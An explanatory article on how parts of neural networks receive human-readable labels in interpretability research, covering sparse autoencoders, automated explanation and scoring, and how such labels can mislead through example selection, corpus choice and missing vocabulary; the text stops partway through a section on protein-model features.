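# Human labels for features inside neural networks, and when they mislead

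## How does a part of a neural network get an English label?

A feature label is a word or short phrase, such as "days of the week" or "legal terms", that describes what one part of a neural network responds to. Labels are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by examining the computations inside it. Those computations produce only numbers, so a person or a second AI model has to look at the texts for which a given number rises and write an English phrase that describes them. Sometimes the phrase describes them badly, and anyone who relies on it will then have wrong expectations about the network.

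### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single built-in unit of the network with one activation per token, and researchers usually say it "fires" when that activation is above zero. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, or 307,200 in all.

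A list of *d* activations is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, which has many more directions for researchers to label than there are neurons. To measure how far the point lies along one direction, researchers multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the products. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Researchers use the word "feature" loosely for any neuron or direction that they try to label.

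*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that most neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. This makes individual neurons a less obvious place to start labeling. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, that the model represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

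A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how concepts can share neurons. The two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and the concepts have directions at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. The vertical neuron has a value of 0.5 when either the first or the second concept is present. That neuron therefore fires on two unrelated concepts, although the two neurons together still distinguish all three. But if the first two concepts occur at the same time, their horizontal parts cancel and the values become ambiguous. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that superposition is therefore useful only when each concept is rare. The paper also gives a real example of the mixing. In a small Pythia model, the built-in coordinate that best tracked apostrophes did so mainly at its highest values,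 while its lower values mostly came from other tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

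$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction, so the second formula adds up these directions in different amounts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) interpret the entry *f<sub>i</sub>* as how much the input uses item *i* of the learned dictionary, and the *i*-th decoder direction as what that item contributes. These items are features in the narrower sense of the word.

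Training pushes toward two goals at once. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many items. The constant α sets the exchange rate between them. Other designs drop the second term and simply keep the few largest entries of *f*. Either way, most of the list is zero for any one input: Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give under 1% of features as the usual share that is active. They put the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features. Some are larger. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries of 2<sup>20</sup> features, a little over a million, on each of three layers of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Google has also published a ready-made set, Gemma Scope 2, for its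 Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes.

The rebuilt activations are only approximate. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the real activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. So even a perfectly labeled dictionary would leave part of the layer undescribed. The training uses no English labels and produces only a numbered list of directions, so the labels have to be added afterwards.

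### Labeling by hand

In the direct method, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, records the feature's activation on every token, and reads the passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. The researcher then writes down what these passages have in common. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label as mathematics, and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which a reader would label as typos.

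Careful researchers look beyond the tokens that activate a feature most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues plotted which tokens activated feature 556 in their dictionary at every strength. Most were apostrophes, especially at high strengths, while the weaker activations were mostly on other punctuation. When they removed the feature from the model's activations, the largest drop was in the model's prediction of the letter "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". The label "apostrophes" is still too broad, because the feature does not fire on all of them. The same dictionary has separate features for apostrophes in other contexts, such as "they'll" and "don't".

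Checking features this carefully takes too long to do for a whole dictionary. At one minute per feature, one person would need more than 4,300 hours to get through a dictionary of 262,144 features, and a minute is short for this sort of check. Kim and colleagues note that studies that rely on manual inspection typically cover around a hundred features.

### Labeling by model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to GPT-4. They were a team at OpenAI, and they labeled every one of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

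1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, drawn from the model's training data, through GPT-2 XL and record how strongly each neuron activates on each token.
2. For one neuron, pick the five excerpts that contain the highest single-token activations.
3. Show these to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

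That description is the label. Other accounts give slightly different counts. *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 examples and the top 20 inputs. The notes also explain that the method relies on the top of the range because the OpenAI team found that highly activating examples helped the explainer more than random ones did.

The method has stayed much the same, but researchers have changed how they present the evidence to the explainer model. Lee and colleagues tried simpler layouts. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 the layouts scored about the same. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source models and tools, put marks around the activating tokens. Its researchers estimated that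 labeling and scoring 1.5 million features this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods, which partly explains why automatic labels are now so common. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) still gives its explainer, GPT-5, only a feature's 15 strongest examples. Zhuo and colleagues give GPT-5.5 both activating passages and the feature's effects on the model's next-token predictions.

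### The simulation score

An automatic label needs some check, and Bills and colleagues built one into their method. A second language model receives the label and a piece of text that played no part in writing the label. It does not see the true activations. From the label alone it has to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The OpenAI team called this model the simulator; the general term is scorer. The label's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true ones *a*, taken over all tokens *t*:

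$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is the score expected by chance. The score depends only on the pattern, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its true size still gets a 1.

In an invented example, a text has six tokens: "Not", "Wednesday", a comma, "but", "Thursday" and a full stop. The neuron's label is "days of the week", so the scorer predicts an activation of 10 on both days and 0 elsewhere. The neuron actually reaches 10 on "Wednesday" and stays at 0 on everything else, including "Thursday". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.63, which many would call a respectable score even though the label is wrong about one of the two days.

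Most features fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain no activation at all. Researchers therefore usually score a label on a mixture of passages with top activations and random passages. The GPT-2 XL labels were scored on five of each, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Cunningham and colleagues used the same mixture for their SAE features, a total of 640 tokens per feature.

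OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short announcement with the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 GPT-2 XL neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues re-ran the original method on random neurons with GPT-4 as explainer and a cheaper scorer, the average score was 0.12. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, SAE features scored better than neurons and other baselines, although the advantage shrank toward the model's last layer. Three of the first five labels in one of their dictionaries read like good English descriptions but scored very differently: "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label.

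According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), most current evaluations of SAE interpretability still use one model to explain a feature and another to score the explanation, though many researchers now use scores that take less compute, such as detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer makes yes-or-no judgments.

### Two readings of a label

A score of 0.63 is hard to interpret until we decide what would make the label true. Huang and colleagues, who audited the GPT-2 XL labels, offer two answers.

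On the strict reading, the feature fires on all and only the inputs that fit the label. If *S(E)* is the set of strings that fit label *E*, and *a(q)* is the feature's activation on input *q*, then for every *q*,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S(E)$$

No one can test a label on every string, so a tester uses a finite sample. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues suggest the four years themselves plus strings such as "pizza" and "$5.75", on which the feature should stay at zero. The tester also has to choose the threshold above which a feature counts as active. Zero is the strictest choice, and a tester who ignores weak activations will count different errors. Finally, the tester has to decide which strings the label covers, because ordinary English is often ambiguous. For example, one GPT-4 label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear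 whether that includes question marks.

On the causal reading, the feature also carries the labeled concept into the model's output. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and a neuron has the label "years". Huang and colleagues would run the model on that prompt again with the neuron's activation set to the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. If the model still outputs 2024, the neuron may well track years without the model using it for this task.

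A label can pass the strict test without explaining how the labelled part affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences, and "full stops" would describe its inputs equally well in either case.

### Silent cases and off-label cases

The strict reading can fail in two ways. In a silent case, the input fits the label but the feature does not fire. In an off-label case, the feature fires on an input that does not fit the label. Huang and colleagues found both in a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day of the week.

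Papers name these errors differently, so the two are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction and the feature's activation as the truth. A silent case is then a false alarm, which they call a Type I error, and it lowers the label's precision, the share of inputs fitting the label on which the feature fires. An off-label case is a Type II error and lowers recall, the share of firing inputs that fit the label. Treating the feature as a detector and the label as the truth instead swaps precision and recall and makes the silent case a miss.

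EleutherAI's researchers describe some labels as too broad or too narrow. Their example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and produces silent cases, where the label applies but the feature doesn't fire. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, so every "won't stop" is an off-label case, where the feature fires but the label doesn't apply. Kim and colleagues explain "feature absorption" as a kind of silent case in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, and a different feature fires on those. "Purity", one of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues examine, measures whether a feature's high activations belong exclusively to the labeled concept. Off-label cases therefore lower purity, but silent cases don't necessarily.

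## Why can a label that fits the strongest examples be wrong about the rest?

The person or model that labels a feature usually sees only the ten or twenty passages that activate it most strongly, so cases that don't fit the label are easy to miss. A label can fit all of those passages and still be wrong about most of the inputs on which the feature fires. It can also depend on which collection of text the researcher searched, as researchers at Google showed in 2021, two years before the OpenAI team labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

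### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran questions from the website Quora through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and picked out the ones that activated neuron 221 in the last layer most strongly. Three of these asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A researcher who stopped there would probably have labeled the neuron "song titles".

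The team then ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia. The top examples for neuron 221 included a plan for a new Everton football stadium, an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber, and a record contract for the band Queen. All three sentences begin with a date and report an event, so "historical events" would have been a reasonable label. Among sentences from a collection of novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

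Neuron 221 was not a special case. The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, the team recorded BERT's last-layer activations on a special token that stands for the whole sentence, which gave 768 numbers. A "neuron" in this study is one of those 768 positions. The team also generated random directions, which are weighted sums of all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights.

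Annotators then judged whether the sentences in sets of ten had something in common, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not which kind of set it was.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
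|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 neurons) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 directions) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Each corpus had only five to eight neuron results, so the exact averages are not very reliable. But the gap between the top-ten sets and the random sentences is far too large to be explained by the small samples.

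### Why the random directions matter

The top ten sentences for random directions shared a pattern just as often as those for neurons. A random direction has arbitrary weights, so there is no reason to expect it to detect anything in particular. Of the results, this one most weakens the case for labeling a neuron from its top examples, because people who label this way assume the examples would be unlikely to share a topic unless the neuron detected that topic.

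Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a neuron is meaningful rather than arbitrary, and takes the study's percentages as the chance of finding a pattern in each case. Finding a pattern multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, which barely changes them. If the study had compared neurons only with random sentences, the difference between 80% and 14% would have looked like strong support for labeling neurons.

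The top sentences did have something in common, but the neuron need not have been the reason. Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sentences. In the sets where they found one, it covered about seven of the ten top sentences, for both neurons and random directions, compared with five of the ten random sentences.

If a model stores concepts in superposition, most concept directions will not line up with single neurons, and neurons may well do no better than random directions. A direction that a sparse autoencoder finds could still do better than both, so the study doesn't show that all directions are equally good.

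### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that the corpora are narrow. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using BERT's activations alone. Quora questions and sentences from novels therefore lie in different regions of the activation space, and the sentences farthest along a given direction in one region can be completely unrelated to those in the other. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Italy are in the Alps and those of Chile are in a desert, so you couldn't work out what "north" means from the landscape of either group.

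Trusting whichever corpus produces the strongest activations doesn't reliably settle the matter. When the team compared the top ten activations in pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, so neither reading was clearly the one based on stronger activations. In the other 62%, one corpus reached higher values, but another corpus might reach higher still.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with a shared topic, which gives annotators a pattern to find. To test this, the team compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 on average where annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010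 where they hadn't. The difference is in the expected direction and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are small, and in two of the four corpora taken separately the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Clustering therefore probably explains part of the illusion, but this test doesn't measure how much.

A few strange sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top example for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. These sentences don't fully explain the illusion either, because it persisted after the team removed the most unusual 10% of questions.

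The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, so some patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

The paper also distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is global, then moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
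- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local* concept is just a cluster. Sentences near "e=mc²" may also be full of symbols, but no direction leads steadily toward more of them.

Labeling a neuron "song titles", without mentioning Quora, implies that it represents a global concept, one that holds across corpora. To measure how common such concepts are, the team sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and tested whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed within a single corpus, but only 1.9% passed in all four. By chance, 1.7% would pass in one corpus and almost none in all four, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. However, the items that passed for the most neurons were the quotation mark and words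 such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten sentences about songs would not think to use as the label.

Top examples can also hide a real concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a direction that mixes ten global concepts in a corpus where each sentence expresses exactly one of them. The top ten sentences might then each express a different concept, and an annotator would see no pattern.

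It isn't clear how far the corpus problem extends to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Van der Ben and colleagues found that changing the corpus can considerably alter the scores of SAE labels while the wording of the labels stays similar. This effect is less dramatic than the one seen in neuron 221.

### How selection misleads within one corpus

A label can be wrong even if the researcher never changes the corpus. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages. Of these, 500 are about battles and have activations between 8 and 10, while the other 9,500 are about assorted subjects and have activations between 1 and 6. The top 20 passages are all about battles, so the researcher labels the feature "battles". But that label fits only 5% of the passages on which the feature fires.

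Searching more text for the strongest examples doesn't help. With ten times as much text, the top 20 passages would come from an even narrower part of the feature's activation range, and they would still all be about battles. Another set of top passages, held back to check the label, would also fit the label.

If the explainer is instead given 20 passages drawn at random from the 10,000, it could easily miss what the feature responds to most strongly. Such a sample contains one battle on average, and about 36% of the time it contains none.

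How a researcher spreads the examples over the range also matters. Suppose a web page shows the same number of passages from each interval of activation (1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 10), leaving out the empty intervals. Battles fill two of the seven remaining intervals, so 29% of the passages shown are about battles, nearly six times their true share. A reader of that page would see that the label has exceptions but would badly underestimate how many.

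Whether "battles" is a bad label depends on how strongly the feature must activate to count as active. If only activations above 7 count, the label is right every time, so defenders of labels based on top examples can argue that the 9,500 weaker activations don't matter much.

### Do the strongest activations matter most?

In a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, a feature contributes three times as much at an activation of 9 as at an activation of 3. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) argued that the largest activations have the most impact on a model's behaviour, and they checked how well labels fit at each level of activation.

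Researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models, and checked the labels of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text. A rating of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 that it was vaguely or distantly related, 2 that it was loosely related to the text where the feature fired, and 3 that it cleanly identified that text.

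At high activations, the ratings were very good for all four features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The labels fitted less well at weaker activations, where the bridge feature also fired on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use when fitting mechanical parts together.

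Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, which have different consequences for the label. A weak activation may represent low confidence or a looser connection to the same idea, in which case the label is still roughly right. Weak activations may also be interference from other features, or occur because the autoencoder failed to separate features cleanly. Or the label may be slightly wrong, in a way that is easier to see when activations are weaker. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct. The team observed that setting very small activations to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests that the very weakest activations are mostly noise, but it doesn't explain those in the middle of the range.

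The check is also limited because the researchers chose the four features for being easy to interpret, and said these features weren't representative. The researchers also rated randomly chosen features, which fitted their labels significantly better than neurons from the previous layer did. That result supports the use of sparse autoencoders, but the BERT study shows why a comparison with random directions would also be useful.

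The ratings cover only text on which the feature fires, so they can reveal when it fires on text that doesn't fit the label, but not when it fails to fire on text that does. Templeton and colleagues had only a basic check for such failures. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. They still warned that many features may represent something narrower than their labels suggest.

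*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the same ratings much less favourably. It looks at the middle of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's range instead of the top, and argues that text at the median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which fits an extreme case but is a poor description of water in general.

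One commenter agreed that nobody should interpret a feature only by its strongest activation, but objected to counting every activation equally, since removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter suggested dividing the sum of the activations that fit the label by the sum of all the feature's activations. For the invented feature, the battle passages average 9 and the others 3.5 if the activations are evenly spread, so battles account for 4,500 of the total 37,750. Weighting by strength raises the label's share from 5% to 12%, which is still a small part of what the feature contributes.

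Each strong activation can matter more than a weak one, while the weak ones matter more in total. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in the image classifier ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each test image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, or 0.2% of the test set, accounted for about 1.5% of the neuron's total effect. On average, the effect on each of these images was about seven and a half times the average across the test set. But even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of the total effect.

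These figures don't transfer directly to sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs and so don't have a long tail of tiny activations across all inputs. But they show that whether "strong activations matter most" is true depends on whether it refers to each activation individually or to all of them together.

The reply works best for someone who cares only about strong activations. A researcher who wants an alarm that goes off when the model is processing something about the Golden Gate Bridge can set a high threshold, where the label is reliable. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested treating every feature as inactive below about half its maximum, but that might leave many tokens with no active feature to explain them.

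The reply doesn't help someone who sees the feature active at an ordinary level and concludes that the model is thinking about the bridge. It is also little help to someone who wants to remove a feature. If a "code error" feature has other functions at lower activations, removing it removes those too. Later parts of the network may also use the weak activations. The same commenter gives the example of a feature that combines the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment. A researcher might understand it well when the bridge part is strong and still have no idea what it means when both parts are weak.

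### Labels from the whole range

Several teams have tried to fix this by showing the explainer weaker examples as well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing the 40 passages shown to the explainer for each feature. Labels based only on the top examples were often concise and accurate about those examples but failed to cover the rest of the activation range. Labels based on passages drawn at random from a broader set covered more of what the feature responds to, but sometimes described the top examples less well. Drawing passages from each tenth of the range ensured that the explainer saw both weak and strong activations, but could produce labels too broad to mean much.

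So the labels change, but they don't simply get better, as the invented feature shows. Forty random passages would include about two battles. Four passages from each tenth would too, because all the battles are in the top tenth. An explainer that needs one phrase to cover two battles and 38 unrelated passages may well choose something as broad as "narrative text".

One compromise is to give the top examples extra weight. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave its explainers up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range. On the invented feature, that would give about 11 battles out of 30, enough to show both the strong response and the exceptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead ranked each feature's stored examples by maximum activation, kept up to 12 from the top, and highlighted only the stretches in each that reached at least 60% of that example's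 peak. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a method that uses up to 16 random examples with nonzero activations. Two labels for the same feature may therefore differ only because their makers chose examples differently.

Oikarinen and Weng changed the form of the label as well as the sample. They described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", and fitted the weights to the neuron's activations on all the images. One neuron was still fairly simple to describe, since it responded to birds throughout its range, with different kinds at different levels. Another, neuron 136, responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on top examples would have missed the animals. A single phrase covering both would have to be very vague, but a list of concepts can name each of them.

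## What happens when no human word fits a feature?

A list of concepts can describe a neuron only if the right concepts are on the list. When none of them fits well, most labeling methods still return the closest one, and the label looks no different from one that fits well.

### The best word on a fixed list

One early method makes this choice explicit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labeled the neurons of image-recognition networks by comparing each one with a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, which ranged from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They used a collection of images called Broden, whose annotations mark where most of these concepts appear in each image. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and counted the neuron as firing wherever it was above that level. They then scored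 each concept by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the part of image *x* where neuron *k* fires, and *L<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the part that shows concept *c*. The top line counts the pixels in both, and the bottom line counts those in at least one. The score is 1 if the two always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label if its score is above 0.04.

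Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 image patches, the concept "bridge" covers 800, and the two overlap on 200. Together they cover 1,600 patches, so the IoU is 200/1,600 = 0.125. If no other concept on the list scores higher, the feature gets the label "bridge", with a score three times the threshold. Yet 80% of the patches on which the feature fires show no bridge, and it doesn't fire on 75% of the patches that do. With the same totals, an overlap of 70 patches would be enough to pass, and 93% of the patches on which the feature fires would then show no bridge.

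A low IoU doesn't always mean this kind of mismatch. A feature that fires on only 100 of the 800 bridge patches, and on nothing else, also scores 100/800 = 0.125, because "bridge" is too broad a label for it. Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of locations as firing, so even an excellent detector of something that fills much of an image will score low. Bau and colleagues used the IoU threshold mainly to compare networks, and changing it affected how many neurons got a label but not how the networks ranked.

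Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgment, using a network trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons for which people had already agreed on a description, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 82% and 91%. They attribute the poor result in the first layer to their list of labels, which has too few words for simple colours and textures. In a higher layer, people described one neuron as detecting windows while the algorithm labelled it with the texture "chequered", and a grid of window panes fits both descriptions.

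Having so many concepts to choose from does not fully explain the matches. Replacing the last layer's neurons with random directions in the same space cut the number of distinct concepts matched by 80%. In the BERT result, by contrast, random directions did as well as neurons. Both the networks and the tests differed. Reaching a minimum score for a concept on a fixed list is probably harder than showing some pattern to a person who is looking for any.

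### Combining words

When no single word fits a feature well, a combination of words may fit better. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but allowed labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They couldn't try every combination, so they built the labels step by step, extending only the ten best at each length.

They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of another place-recognition network. For unit 106, the best single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-term formula, which included pitches, baseball fields, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The neuron detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was just the closest word on the list. Someone who knew only that label would have expected the neuron not to respond to a tennis match.

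Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for ten, and longer formulas added little. Some rise is guaranteed, because a search that allows ten terms also allows one, but a 68% increase shows that single words left out a good deal. The average was still low even with ten concepts. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained part may be noise, mistakes by the neurons, or concepts that aren't in Broden.

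They then read the ten-term formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 31% of these neurons fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 neurons had a meaningful pattern, which took three forms:

- For 50 neurons, the words in the formula were related, such as several kinds of tower.
- For 28, the words looked unrelated but the images had something in common. One formula read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and what these share is vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation.
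- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The list had no entry for what the vertical-rails neuron detects, though English can describe it in two words. The best single entry would have been misleading. The formula is more accurate than any one entry, but a reader still has to look at the images to work out what cradles and buses have in common.

The second experiment used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The available concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words in the data, and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. The labels' fit was still improving past 30 terms. Some neurons had a simple description, such as one that fires when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. For many others, any short label built from these concepts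 leaves out part of the behaviour, and a person cannot keep a 30-term label in mind.

A good fit can also be uninformative. The formula for unit 473 requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Its IoU is 0.586, several times higher than the average for the image neurons, yet Mu and Andreas mark the neuron's role as "unclear". Almost every sentence contains a noun, so the formula probably fits most inputs. Any neuron that fires on most inputs would then overlap with it, whatever its role.

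### Sparse autoencoders and human annotations

These were all single neurons, and SAE features are supposed to mix concepts less. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAE features match concepts that people have marked in images. It uses two datasets, one labelled with 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other with 80 kinds of everyday object.

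They started from each concept and looked for the feature that matched it best. Their score, F1, combines precision (here, the share of the feature's firings that fit the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's examples on which the feature fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The invented bridge feature has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.22.

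Groups of up to three features, counted as firing if any one of them fired, consistently matched the annotations better than the best single feature. When a separate run allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer, but some used more than ten. So even when a concept is present in the SAE, there may be no single feature that the concept's name fits. On the bird data, the matches also scored well below a simple classifier trained on the original activations, so some of the information about these attributes didn't appear in individual features.

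Klotz and colleagues also ran the test on an untrained SAE. Its features are arbitrary, but its best matches still improved as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. This is expected, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by luck. If each arbitrary feature has an independent 0.1% chance of reaching some score with a given concept, the chance that at least one reaches it is 12% with 128 features and 98% with 4,096. The team therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score from every result. The best match also improves by chance when a method starts from a feature and searches a longer list of words.

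To check whether a matched feature responds to the concept, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with and without a car. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 of everyday scenes. A feature correctly labeled "spotted breast" should switch on when the spots appear. For one common SAE design, the match with the bird annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The better match came from features that correlated with the attribute but did not depend on it.

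The feature that best matched "sports ball", for example, had four strongest images that were all about tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. The features matched to the bird attribute "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, including some whose orange was underneath. Some mismatches come from the annotations rather than the SAE. Some birds with visibly striped breasts weren't annotated as having them, so a feature that correctly detected striped breasts would score lower for firing on those birds.

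### Protein features and biological databases

Features can lack a label even in a field with a large technical vocabulary, such as biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a protein language model reads as tokens. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small protein model called ESM-2 and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a public database of what is known about the parts of each chain. They labeled a feature if its F1 with some concept was above 0.5, and fewer than 20% of the features met that threshold.

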